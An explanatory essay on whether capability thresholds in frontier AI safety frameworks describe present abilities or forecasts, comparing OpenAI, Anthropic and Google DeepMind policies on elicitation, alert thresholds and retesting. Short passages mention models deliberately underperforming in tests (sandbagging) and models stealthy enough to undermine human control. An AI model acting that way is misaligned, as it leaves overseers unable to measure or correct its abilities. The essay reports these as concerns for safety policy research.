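# Do AI capability thresholds describe present abilities or forecasts of near-term risk?

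## What capability thresholds are and what a risk level could be claiming

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states which dangerous abilities it will look for in its most advanced models and how it will protect against them if it finds them. The main part of the framework is a set of capability thresholds. Each threshold describes an ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. Safeguards are measures against misuse, theft of the model, or harmful action by the model itself. When a company releases a model, it reports where the model stands against these thresholds, and the main conclusion is usually whether the model has reached a given level.

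That line could mean several things. The company may be describing its test results, what a skilled attacker could do with the model this week, what the model will do once better tools exist, or even what the next model will do. So two companies with equally capable models could publish opposite lines without either misreporting a number.

### From a described ability to a duty

The frameworks cover a short list of harms. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its survey *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists three areas of emerging agreement: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and autonomous behaviour, which includes AI systems that automate AI research. Waiting for a first accident would be unwise with these harms, and the companies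 wrote most of their rules before any model had the ability in question. The rules therefore take an "if-then" form: if a model gains the ability, the developer must apply the safeguards.

A developer starts with a threat model, an account of how someone with access to the model could cause mass harm, and identifies the ability that this route depends on. A description of that ability becomes the threshold. Capability evaluations are the tests and studies that serve as evidence of whether a particular model has the ability, such as a set of questions on laboratory troubleshooting or a trial in which some novices work with the model and others without it. Someone with authority reads the results and makes a determination, the developer's formal decision on whether the model has reached the threshold. If it has, safeguards are required, and the developer has to hold back release (and, at the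 higher levels, further training) until they are good enough. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by a research group that tests models for dangerous abilities, counts nine policies with capability thresholds, nine with conditions for halting a release and eight with conditions for halting development.

A capability threshold concerns what a model could do without safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum separates this from a later test of whether the model is acceptable to release with its safeguards on. Crossing a threshold therefore does not by itself make the released product dangerous. A company can call a release safe because the model lacks the dangerous ability or because the company has made that ability hard to reach, but only the first reason is a claim about a capability threshold.

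Developers could have tied safeguards to something other than abilities, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews the alternatives. The computing power used in training is easy to count but a crude guide, because better algorithms can yield a dangerous model with less of it. A direct limit on risk would be closest to what people care about. Aviation regulators set one, as a probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they have a long record of failures to work from, which nobody has for AI. Abilities are more closely related to harm than computing power is, and easier to measure than risk. A capability threshold is still "an indirect proxy for risk", though, and much of the disagreement over what a level means comes from people who want to use the proxy for slightly different purposes.

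The practice is recent. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) based its "AI safety levels" loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials, and credited Paul Christiano and ARC Evals (now METR) with developing the general approach. OpenAI published a trial version of its own policy on 18 December 2023. On 17 May 2024, Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced "critical capability levels" and tests to detect when a model was approaching one. That same month, sixteen companies promised similar policies at an AI summit in Seoul.

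Governments have since begun to make the voluntary practice mandatory. California's law, in force since 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and describe the thresholds they use. New York copied those requirements, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains, and its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). In the European Union, a code of practice under the AI Act commits signatories to measurable risk tiers defined by what models can do. California lets each developer choose its thresholds, so the law does not settle what a level means. Ambiguity in a framework matters more now, though, because the developer has a legal duty to comply with its own text.

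### The wording, the score and the decision

Readers of a company's announcement can easily confuse the wording of a threshold, the test score used as a proxy for it, and the determination of whether a model has reached it.

A capability threshold is usually worded as a description of an ability. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is at the "High" level for biology if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. The Anthropic threshold that METR lists alongside it is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, and Google DeepMind's depends on additional expected harm "at severe scale". None of these thresholds specifies a unit of measurement. No ethical test measures them directly, because that would require giving a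 novice the model and seeing whether they produce a weapon.

The word "can" is also ambiguous. A healthy but untrained thirty-year-old can run a marathon if "can" means that she could do it after six months of training, but not if it means that she could do it now. Most thresholds contain "can" or "ability" but don't specify which sense the company means.

Since developers cannot test the wording, they test stand-ins and score them. OpenAI attaches "indicative thresholds" to its automated tests. These are scores, fixed in advance, which suggest that a model may have reached the real threshold. A developer can also set an alert threshold, a test result placed below the capability threshold on purpose, to warn that the model may soon get there. The distance between the two is the safety buffer. This makes a high score awkward to interpret from outside. Above an indicative threshold, it is evidence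 that the model may already have the dangerous ability. Above an alert threshold, it is what the developer expects to see while the model still lacks it. (The policies of xAI and Magic rely more heavily on benchmark numbers than most, as METR notes, and there the wording and the score come close to merging.)

People decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group considers the scores along with other relevant evidence, such as doubts about how well a test worked. It can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper study. At the first launch under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reported the group's finding that o3 and o4-mini "do not reach the High threshold" in any category.

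Besides "reached" and "not reached", companies use two other phrases that are easy to misread. A company that "cannot rule out" a capability means that its tests no longer show that the model lacks the ability, but do not show that the model has it either. A company that has "treated" a model "as" belonging to a level means that it has applied that level's safeguards. In a precautionary designation, the developer applies a level's safeguards because it cannot rule the capability out, without finding that the capability is present. Anthropic (2026) describes its experience with biology in roughly these terms. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not establish that the risk is high.

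The word "level" makes it easier to confuse a model's abilities with the safeguards applied to it. In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic explained that a label such as "ASL-3" (AI safety level 3) refers primarily to a set of safety measures, and only informally to a model whose abilities call for them. A headline that a model "is ASL-3" might therefore mean that the model was found to have those abilities, or that its developer chose to apply those measures.

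### Four claims behind one sentence

Suppose a company announces that its new model is below the threshold for biological weapons. It could mean any of the following.

1. What this model did in the tests. This is a record of something that has already happened, with particular prompts, particular tools and a particular number of attempts. The company can be nearly certain of it, and it covers nothing that the testers did not try. Amazon's policy, as METR quotes it, comes close to this reading when it applies safeguards once "evaluations demonstrate" a crossing.

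2. What a capable attacker could get from the model today. An attacker may try harder than the testers did. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability, through prompts, tools, more computing at run time, or fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. The difference between what a test drew out and what a better effort could draw out is the elicitation gap. OpenAI designs its tests to approximate what an adversary could extract, which puts its 2025 text near this claim.

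3. What the same model will do within months. The model itself stays as it is, but people find better ways to fine-tune it, and they build better scaffolds (a scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts). Anthropic planned in 2023 to repeat its tests every three months partly to catch gains of this kind. The claim matters most where someone else already holds a copy of the model, because the developer cannot then take the copy back when a better scaffold appears.

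4. What the developer's next model will do before the next round of tests. This concerns a system that may not have finished training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) attached duties to levels that the company had reached "(or are forecasted to reach)", and illustrated the point with a made-up case in which staff project a "critical" cyber risk within six months, once a new model finishes training. In that case the projection alone is enough to stop the training until there are sufficient protections.

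Claims 1 and 2 differ in how hard somebody tries, claims 2 and 3 in the date and therefore the quality of the tools, and claims 3 and 4 in the model. Claim 2 already goes beyond anything the company has observed, even though the usual division between present ability and forecast counts it as present ability. Anthropic conceded in its first policy that nobody can put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do, so a statement about the best possible attacker is an estimate even when it is about today.

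### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer tests a model for a dangerous ability on a scale from 0 to 100. The model scores 42 in the routine tests and would score 52 with the best elicitation currently possible. In three months, with better tools, the same model would score 61. The developer's next model arrives in five months and scores 75, and the next full round of tests is six months away. Suppose also that the test measures the ability perfectly, so the threshold can be a score instead of a description.

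| Claim | Score | If the threshold is 60 | If the threshold is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. This model in the routine tests | 42 | Below | Below |
| 2. This model today, in the hands of a capable attacker | 52 | Below | Above: act now |
| 3. This model in three months, with better tools | 61 | Above: act now | Above: act now |
| 4. The next model, in five months | 75 | Above: act now | Above: act now |

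With the threshold at 60, a company that means claim 1 or claim 2 can truthfully announce that the model has not reached the level. A company that means claim 3 or claim 4 would start putting safeguards in place for the same model on the same day. Even if the two companies agree about everything the model can do now, they disagree about whether the announcement should include a crossing three or five months away.

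If the threshold is lowered to 50, claims 1 and 2 also diverge. The routine score is still below the threshold, so "not reached" accurately describes the test results, but an attacker who put in the effort would already have the dangerous ability. The disagreement is then about the present, and it depends on whether the company is reporting its test results or what its model can do.

For many models, the choice of reading makes no difference. All four claims would put the model above a threshold of 30 and below a threshold of 90. They conflict only when the threshold is between 42 and 75. Early on, models were far short of every threshold, so a company could leave the meaning of its levels vague without much consequence. That has changed in at least some areas. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that some of its models had clearly approached its thresholds, but that it remained unsure whether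 they had passed them.

The table includes numbers that no real company would have on the day of the tests. The developer knows the 42, and has some idea of the 52 if it has put in the extra effort. Nobody has observed the 61 or the 75. How much the choice between the four claims matters in practice, and what the downsides of each choice are, therefore depends on three factual questions.

The practical difference between claims 1, 2 and 3 depends on how much a finished model can still gain from better elicitation and fine-tuning. In the example, the model gains 10 points from more effort now and another 9 from three months of better tools. If real gains are usually close to zero, the three claims nearly always lead to the same answer. If gains are usually 30 points, readers learn very little from a routine score.

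A developer that acts on claim 4 is relying on the forecast of 75, so it matters whether anyone can forecast the next crossing. If the forecast could just as easily have been 55, which is below the threshold of 60, the developer has only about an even chance of being right that the threshold will be crossed.

How each reading affects the timing of safeguards depends on lead time, the time a developer needs to build, test and switch on a safeguard. With the threshold at 60, the invented model crosses within three months of the tests. If the safeguards take four months, a developer who starts work on the day of the tests is at least a month late, and one who waits for the crossing is four months late. If the crossing never comes, a developer who started early has wasted money and may have needlessly turned away legitimate biologists.

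## The view that a level states what a model can do now

On this view, a company that places its model at a level is saying that the model has the dangerous ability today, and placing it below the level means that it doesn't. What the next model will do is a matter for planning. Two of the four claims fit this view, one about what the model did in the tests (claim 1) and one about what a capable attacker could get from it (claim 2). Claim 2 is the version worth defending, because attackers can go further than the testers did, which makes claim 1 a weak basis for deciding on safeguards.

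### The case for the present tense

Outsiders can disprove a claim about what a model can do now. If a company says its model cannot find unknown flaws in well-protected software, anyone with access to the model and current tools can try to find one with it, and a single clear success refutes the claim. If the company instead forecasts that its next model will find such flaws within six months, outsiders cannot test the forecast until the six months are over. Even then, the model's failure to find any would not refute the forecast if the company had put the odds at 60%.

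Reading levels this way also makes the company easier to hold to account. If a level describes what a model can do now, a company that releases a model above the level without the promised safeguards has broken its own rule, whatever it believed at the time. If a level is a forecast, a critic has to show that the forecast was unreasonable when the company made it, mostly from records that only the company has.

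False alarms can also damage a company's credibility. An early alarm costs the company money and turns away some legitimate users, and if no model then crosses the threshold, staff and governments will take the next alarm less seriously. A company that announces only abilities its models already have can still be wrong about the present, but it never has to explain why a predicted ability failed to arrive. Neither OpenAI nor the Frontier Model Forum makes this argument about false alarms, which is an interpretation of what their texts imply.

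The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to arguing that levels should exclude forecasts, but neither it nor the European Union's code of practice quite demands this. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) favors capability thresholds partly because they are "more straightforward to measure" than direct limits on risk, which depend on uncertain estimates of future harm. This argument compares measures of ability with measures of harm, so it does not cover forecasts of ability. The Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) allows testers to estimate how a model's abilities might develop, but advises readers to treat such projections "with caution and as indicative only". The European Union's code gives similar support by using measurable risk tiers.

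Thresholds worded in the present tense are also harder to check than they seem. Companies qualify the help a model gives as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers have to use their own judgement about how much help that is. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools of 2021 and Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, while Amazon and Meta compare it with whatever is publicly available at the time. If the baseline moves, a model can drop below a threshold without changing, because other tools have caught up with it. Two companies could therefore report on the present abilities of equally capable models and publish opposite findings.

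### How OpenAI reaches a determination

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, is the clearest example of a framework built mainly on present ability. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework may soon change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it.

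OpenAI sets levels only for abilities that meet five criteria, one of which is that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement meet the criteria. Several other worrying abilities, such as carrying out a long attack without human direction, go on a separate research list, partly because OpenAI does not yet think it can measure them rigorously enough.

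Each of the three areas has a High and a Critical threshold. High means that a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical means that it opens a new route. Nearly all the wording is in the present tense. At the High level for biology, the model "can provide" novices with the assistance described earlier. At the Critical level for cybersecurity, a model with tools "can identify and develop functional zero-day exploits" (attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) in many well-protected real-world systems, without human help.

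Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on every model the framework covers. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that these tests have to be easy to repeat because the company can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. In biology, the tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI compares each score with the test's indicative threshold.

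More expensive studies, called deep dives, check what the automated tests seem to show. They can include experts who try to get dangerous help from the model, laboratory studies, and assessments by outside organisations. OpenAI does not run them for every model. Staff put the automated results and any doubts about them into a Capabilities Report, which the Safety Advisory Group uses to decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or to ask for a deep dive. If every score is below its indicative threshold, the group may stop there. If it decides the model has crossed a capability threshold, it recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject, overseen by a board committee.

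Outsiders can check only part of this. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing and its reasoning for major releases, with redactions where it thinks they are necessary. It will bring in independent testers if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing and such testing is "available and feasible". A finding that outsiders can check is also worth less if they can't easily check whether OpenAI has met the duty that follows from it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, says the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI mostly left out how sure it has to be that the safeguards work, though it praises the clearer account of how tests and safeguards fit together.

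### The attacker that the tests imitate

OpenAI wants its tests to draw out nearly everything that the attacker in its threat model could get from the model it is about to deploy. To do this, testers use the most capable settings, the "best presently-available scaffolds", and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, even if OpenAI has to make one specially. They also match their effort to the access that attackers will have. If OpenAI plans to release the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, with which anyone can run and modify it), testers should fine-tune the model as an attacker would.

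These instructions make sense only if OpenAI means claim 2. If OpenAI wanted to report only what its product did in testing, it would leave the model's refusals in place. It removes them because an attacker may get past them. The standard also differs from claim 3, because the word "presently" means that testers have to use the best scaffold that exists but don't have to guess at next year's. In 2026, OpenAI found that its Astra model had reached Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains this finding in the same way, stating that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access".

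A level under version 2 describes a model together with an assumed attacker and a date. If any of the three changes, the finding can change. A novice with a chat window and a team with the weights may get quite different results from the same model, and OpenAI would have to test for each differently.

### Where OpenAI brings in the future

The same framework contains several rules that don't fit a strict present-tense reading. Directly after the elicitation standard, OpenAI says that because people keep improving scaffolds and other techniques, it regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. It "incorporate[s] this uncertainty" into its assessments, though it gives no figure for the allowance. In the invented example, the model scored 52 with the best elicitation available today, and the threshold was 55. A company that took the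 lower bound seriously would hesitate to announce "not reached", even if it were certain about the 52. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's legal duties, repeats the lower-bound wording and adds "appropriate safety margins". It also mentions models that OpenAI has treated as crossing a threshold because it could not rule this out.

OpenAI also uses forecasts to decide when to start some of the work. If a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, the company starts on the safeguards before making any formal determination. This is compatible with the present-tense view, because OpenAI still waits until the model has the ability before determining that it has crossed the threshold. The rule for Critical is harder to reconcile with that view, because it gives a forecast the same effect as a finding. Models that "have reached or are forecasted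 to reach" the level need extra safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release them. The likely reason is that a Critical model could cause harm before testing is finished, either because someone steals it or through its own actions inside the company. The rule does not specify how far ahead OpenAI should forecast or how confident it has to be.

The levels for AI self-improvement mix the present and the future in a single definition. A model is Critical if it can fully automate AI research, and OpenAI counts either of two signs as enough. The leading indicator is an AI agent that does a research scientist's work better than any human. The lagging indicator is that progress has sped up, so that an improvement as large as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks, for instance), and that this pace holds for several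 months.

A company that waited for the lagging indicator would be very late. At four weeks per generation, three months of sustained acceleration would produce about three generations of models before the company could be sure it had reached the level. The leading indicator is also an ability that a model has or lacks today, but OpenAI cares about it because of the acceleration likely to follow.

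The High level for self-improvement describes a present ability, but it is even further from describing a present danger. A model reaches it when its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI sets the threshold there because self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate" at that point, and because the large investments in safety and security needed for Critical must already be well advanced by then. It does not argue that such an assistant could cause a catastrophe. The threshold is meant to give OpenAI time to prepare for Critical.

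The 2023 trial version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework said its processes were meant to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect". In 2025 the company described the framework as its approach to "tracking and preparing for" dangerous abilities. This description left out the word "forecast", although the rules still included forecasts. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected to OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion under the framework, arguing that a company needs to be evaluating risks "long before they become problems".

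### How other companies word the same duty

METR found that seven of the twelve company policies it compared include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities. The newest edition of this comparison in METR's list of publications in July 2026 was from December 2025, so the comparison below reflects the policies as of that date, and some companies have since revised theirs.

| Company | What testing should match or reach | When to test again |
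|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | What realistic attackers could get, assuming that they can bypass refusals or steal the model | After a fourfold rise in effective computing power, or six months of better fine-tuning and elicitation |
| OpenAI | The full capability that the assumed adversary could extract | When access or features change significantly, or an update brings unexpected gains |
| Google DeepMind | The systems that people "will likely" build with the model | When a new version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better |
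| Meta | The tools and scaffolds in the "current ecosystem" that a particular attacker might use | After a first round of tests, if the model does well enough in them |
| Microsoft | The resources of the attackers in each threat model, including fine-tuning for the dangerous skill | At least every six months |
| Amazon | The "outer bounds" of the model's critical abilities | Before major updates that could add to its abilities |
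| G42 | The model's best performance, using prompts, fine-tuning and tools to overcome refusals | Throughout the model's life |

Most of these are versions of claim 2 that assume different attackers. Meta's wording is the most firmly tied to the present. Google DeepMind's is the least, because its testers try to assess systems that other people have yet to build, which is close to claim 3. Amazon's position is harder to classify. Its rule about what tests "demonstrate" is nearly claim 1, but Amazon also wants those tests to find the limit of what the model can do.

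Anthropic's version reverses the burden of proof. To classify a model as below the threshold, researchers had to show that they could not get sufficiently useful results from it even with an attacker's resources. They also had to do some basic fine-tuning on every model, whereas OpenAI gives fine-tuning as an example of what testers should do if it releases the weights.

METR found no such commitment in the policies of five companies, Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA. If one of them announced that a model was below a dangerous level, readers could not assume that the company meant more than claim 1. The European code closes part of this gap for companies that sign it. It requires elicitation of "at least a state-of-the-art level", a standard that depends on what the field can do and not on the attacker a company imagines.

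The Frontier Model Forum advises developers that ordinary product testing falls short because safety training hides abilities that even attackers with few resources can recover through a well-chosen prompt or basic fine-tuning. It recommends that testers sort a model's failures by cause, because a bad prompt or a broken tool is easy to fix, unlike a real lack of skill. It also notes that developers usually test models one at a time, and that better elicitation of one model will not show what an attacker can do by using one model for the ideas and another for the practical details.

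### Showing that an ability is absent

The main objection to the present-tense view is that tests are much better at finding an ability than at showing that it isn't there. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make this argument in full in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. A model that completes a task can do it, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or need a prompt, scaffold or fine-tuning that the testers didn't find, and nobody has a principled way to tell which. They cite a test of attacks on a common type of software flaw, where a new scaffold raised the same model's score from 5% to 71%. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might also learn what it lacks from material that a user gives it.

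This weakens the argument from checking. A company can release a model without extra safeguards if it finds that the model has not reached the level. Outsiders can refute that finding with a single demonstration, but the company can never prove it as conclusively.

OpenAI's position is compatible with Barnett and Thiergart's, although the two seem opposed at first. OpenAI writes that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. Barnett and Thiergart are talking about the task in the test, while OpenAI is talking about the much broader ability in the threshold. A model that can troubleshoot one laboratory protocol has shown only that ability, which is far short of guiding a novice to a weapon. A model that cannot troubleshoot any protocol probably can't guide the novice either, provided that the testers tried hard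 enough, and the objection is only about that condition.

For misuse by people, though, a company only needs its testers to get more out of the model than attackers will, not to find the most it could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle. Testers can use versions without safety training and can fine-tune for the dangerous skill, and they keep that advantage as long as nobody steals the weights. But in 2024 Barnett and Thiergart thought it "extremely likely" that existing tests were missing abilities or routes to harm. They expected testers to outdo amateurs but not necessarily governments, whose skills are largely secret. On that reasoning, OpenAI's method is better justified for the High biology level, which concerns novices, than for a Critical cyber level, where a foreign intelligence service might want to exploit the model's abilities.

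The method is weakest where the danger comes from the model acting on its own. A model might use abilities that no human tester managed to bring out, or deliberately do badly in the tests, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI lists sandbagging as a research topic and suggests either finding elicitation methods that overcome it or using "a conservative upper bound" on the model's results without sandbagging. But Barnett and Thiergart deny that tests can supply an upper bound.

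Defenders of the present-tense view can reply that a finding only needs to hold until the next test. The Frontier Model Forum suggests treating results as valid for a limited time, because a model that fails a test with today's tools may pass it with later ones, and techniques often improve rapidly just after a release. OpenAI repeats its assessment when it opens a model to fine-tuning, releases the weights, adds significant features, or finds that an update is unexpectedly capable. For outside improvements in technique, it promises only to monitor the field and reassess "as needed".

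A fixed date for retesting would be better. In the invented example, the model that scores 52 today reaches 61 in three months as tools improve. If the threshold is 60, a company that tests every three months detects the change almost immediately, while one that tests every six months leaves the model without the required safeguards for about three months. Retesting works well as long as the company controls the model and can add safeguards to it. It does little for a model whose weights are already public, because the company cannot recall the copies if it later finds that the model has reached the threshold. However its thresholds are worded, a company that releases weights has to consider what people will be able to do with them for as long as they circulate.

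Treating a level as a forecast would not solve the problem either. Barnett and Thiergart are just as sceptical that tests can predict what future models will do. They note that such forecasts usually depend on a milder ability appearing first as a warning sign, when it could instead arrive together with the dangerous one. They argue that tests can mark "the latest point at which action must be taken". A developer that needs months to build its safeguards would have to start before that point.

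## The view that a level should give warning before the capability arrives

If a company waits for proof of a dangerous ability before it starts work on safeguards, the safeguards will arrive some months after the ability. Under the warning view, the company acts at a point below the dangerous ability, which is meant to close that gap. "Not reached" then means more than it does on the present-tense view, because the company is claiming both that the model lacks the ability today and that neither the same model with better tools (claim 3) nor the next model (claim 4) will have it before the next round of tests.

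Companies test only at intervals, and a model can gain a dangerous ability between one round and the next. Safeguards also take time to put in place. For models at its misuse thresholds, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a security standard whose examples include dedicated insider-risk teams, background checks and round-the-clock incident response. A company can't hire and vet those people within a week of a worrying test result. It also can't take back a model that has already been stolen or published.

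Advance warning matters more for theft than for misuse through a chat window. To prevent misuse, a company can mostly rely on testing each model before release and holding it back until the safeguards work. If the safeguards are slow, the company loses some sales, but there is no other harm. A thief, however, can take the weights on the day training ends, whether or not the company has released the model, so the security has to be in place before then.

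Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, set different deadlines for security and for protections against misuse. Security had to be adequate before a model reached a dangerous level of capability, so the company had to anticipate when that would happen. Protections against misuse had to be adequate later, before the company released such a model, and that deadline didn't require a forecast.

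### An alarm set below the level

For most of the dangers it covers, DeepMind sets an alert threshold below the critical capability level, its name for a capability threshold. Staff run "early warning evaluations", which test for specific dangerous abilities. A result at the alert threshold means that the model may reach the critical level before they next assess it.

Version 1.0 of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set the size of the safety buffer before a critical capability level. DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with model size, the amount of data and improvements in algorithms) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The tests had to be easy enough that a model would pass them at least one such interval before it reached the critical level. A model that failed them would therefore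 reach that level no sooner than the next round of tests.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) explains the logic most plainly. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company writes, "we can assume" that models developed before the next regular tests will not reach the critical level. This is claim 4, and the company relies on it for every model that doesn't set off an alert. A DeepMind report therefore describes the tested model ("critical level not reached") and, when no alert has gone off, also makes a forecast about models that don't exist yet.

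The split isn't complete. A footnote in version 1.0 defined a model's capabilities to include whatever "reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning and scaffolding would add, so the critical level itself includes claim 3. Version 3.0, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), had the company determine whether a model "has met or will meet" a level.

The rules around the alert have changed more than the idea behind it. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), which AGORA preserves in an unofficial copy, uses the term "alert threshold" and no longer sets fixed testing intervals.

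| Version | When DeepMind tests for dangerous abilities | What it may do after an alert, besides adding safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress | Hold development or release, or add more precise tests, if safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | "Regularly", and when a model may be an exceptional jump | Hold development or release if safeguards fall short; add more assessments if the model is still far from the level |
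| 3.0 (September 2025) | Before a new frontier model's first outside release, then after meaningful gains | Add more assessments if the model is still far from the level |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Much as in 3.0, with lighter checks on later versions | Change the alert threshold if the model is still far from the level and the risk is acceptable |

The Gemini 3.1 Pro card mentions a "fixed cadence" of testing but doesn't give the interval. An outsider who reads that a model is below the alert threshold therefore knows that DeepMind expects no crossing before the next tests, but not when those tests will be.

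In version 3.1, DeepMind also writes that it may settle on the specific safeguards only "when a T/CCL is reached" (a tracked or critical level), because it can't always anticipate what will be appropriate. That is reasonable for filters and monitoring, which depend on how attackers behave at the time. For security, waiting would waste the early warning, which is needed because some of the work has to start before the level is reached.

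### The tracked levels

Version 3.1 of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added a lower kind of threshold, the tracked capability level, for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". One of the two tracked levels covers help for people with low or medium resources who want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their own situation that the company can't rule out them seriously undermining human control. DeepMind explains in an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) that the tracked levels should help it spot "less extreme risks sooner".

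*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, explains that an alert threshold indicates that something worse may be coming, while a tracked level marks an ability that matters in its own right. A model that reaches a tracked level needs an assessment of the remaining risk and proportionate safeguards, even if the critical level is years away.

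Lowering the threshold is a second way to get early action, and it needs no forecast. The threshold can still describe present abilities, so outsiders can in principle show that the company got it wrong. In practice, they would struggle to do so for the weapons and stealth levels. The reviewer points out that the weapons levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", which DeepMind doesn't explain, and calls the definition for stealth "notably vague".

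### How far below the threshold the alarm should sit

DeepMind publishes no formula for its alert thresholds, but one follows from what a warning is for. Suppose a model scores just under the alert threshold A today, so nobody acts. The next tests are D months away. At that point the alarm goes off and staff start on the safeguards, which have a lead time of L months. If the company wants the safeguards switched on before the model passes the capability threshold T, the model must not get from A to T in less than D + L months. If scores rise by r points a month, the model gains r(D + L) points in that time. The highest safe alert threshold is therefore

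A = T − r(D + L)

If, in the earlier invented example with the threshold at 60, the next tests are three months away and the safeguards take two months, the alert threshold is five months of progress below 60. With the best elicitation, that model went from 52 to 61 in three months as tools improved, a gain of 3 points a month, which puts the alert threshold at 60 − 3 × 5 = 45. If the rate is instead taken from the developer's next model, which scored 75 after five months, the gain is 23 points, or 4.6 a month, and the alert threshold is 60 − 4.6 × 5 = 37.

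Suppose one company sets its alarm at a score of 37 and another sets it at 45. If a model scores 40, the first company would start building safeguards and the second would carry on as before. The two could agree on the score, the threshold, the test dates and the lead time, and differ only on whether the warning is supposed to cover the next model.

Unlike this formula, DeepMind's own definition accounts for D but not L, because its alert flags a crossing that may come before the next assessment. With gains of 3 points a month, that rule would set the alert at 51. A model scoring 50 today would not trigger it until the next tests, when it would score 59. The model would then cross the threshold about ten days later, with the safeguards still seven weeks from ready. For cases like this, DeepMind promised in Version 1.0 to stop or add further protections if an alert came before the safeguards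 were ready. A company can therefore leave out the lead time, as long as it is willing to stop.

The formula also works only if the score reflects the best elicitation available. The invented model scored 42 in its routine tests and 52 with more effort. The routine score would not set off an alarm at 45, even though the model would cross the threshold within three months. A company that relies on routine scores has to subtract the 10-point elicitation gap as well, which lowers the alarm from 45 to 35.

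A new model brings its 23-point gain all at once, not at 4.6 points a month. The formula still works if only one new model appears during the D + L months. If two appear, each with a gain that size, the buffer has to be 46 points and the alarm drops to 14, a score almost any useful model would reach. A company that releases models in quick succession has to test more often or accept an alarm that goes off nearly all the time.

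In the glossary to version 3.1, DeepMind describes alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than critical levels. That margin would give enough warning if capabilities improved slowly or tests were frequent. DeepMind doesn't publish its estimate of r or its figures for D and L, so outsiders can't check whether the margin is enough.

### Why weapons tests need more caution than research tests

DeepMind is more conservative about elicitation when it tests for misuse than when it tests whether a model can speed up AI research. It reasons that people who want a weapon may put far more effort into getting help from a model than DeepMind puts into assessing the risk, so its misuse tests need a margin for what those people might find. But it doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort than it does into using models to speed up AI research, and if a model could make its own researchers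 much faster, they would probably have noticed.

The company may therefore judge its research levels partly by its own rate of progress. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) uses this kind of evidence. DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. Some components of the work are becoming automated, but humans remain involved.

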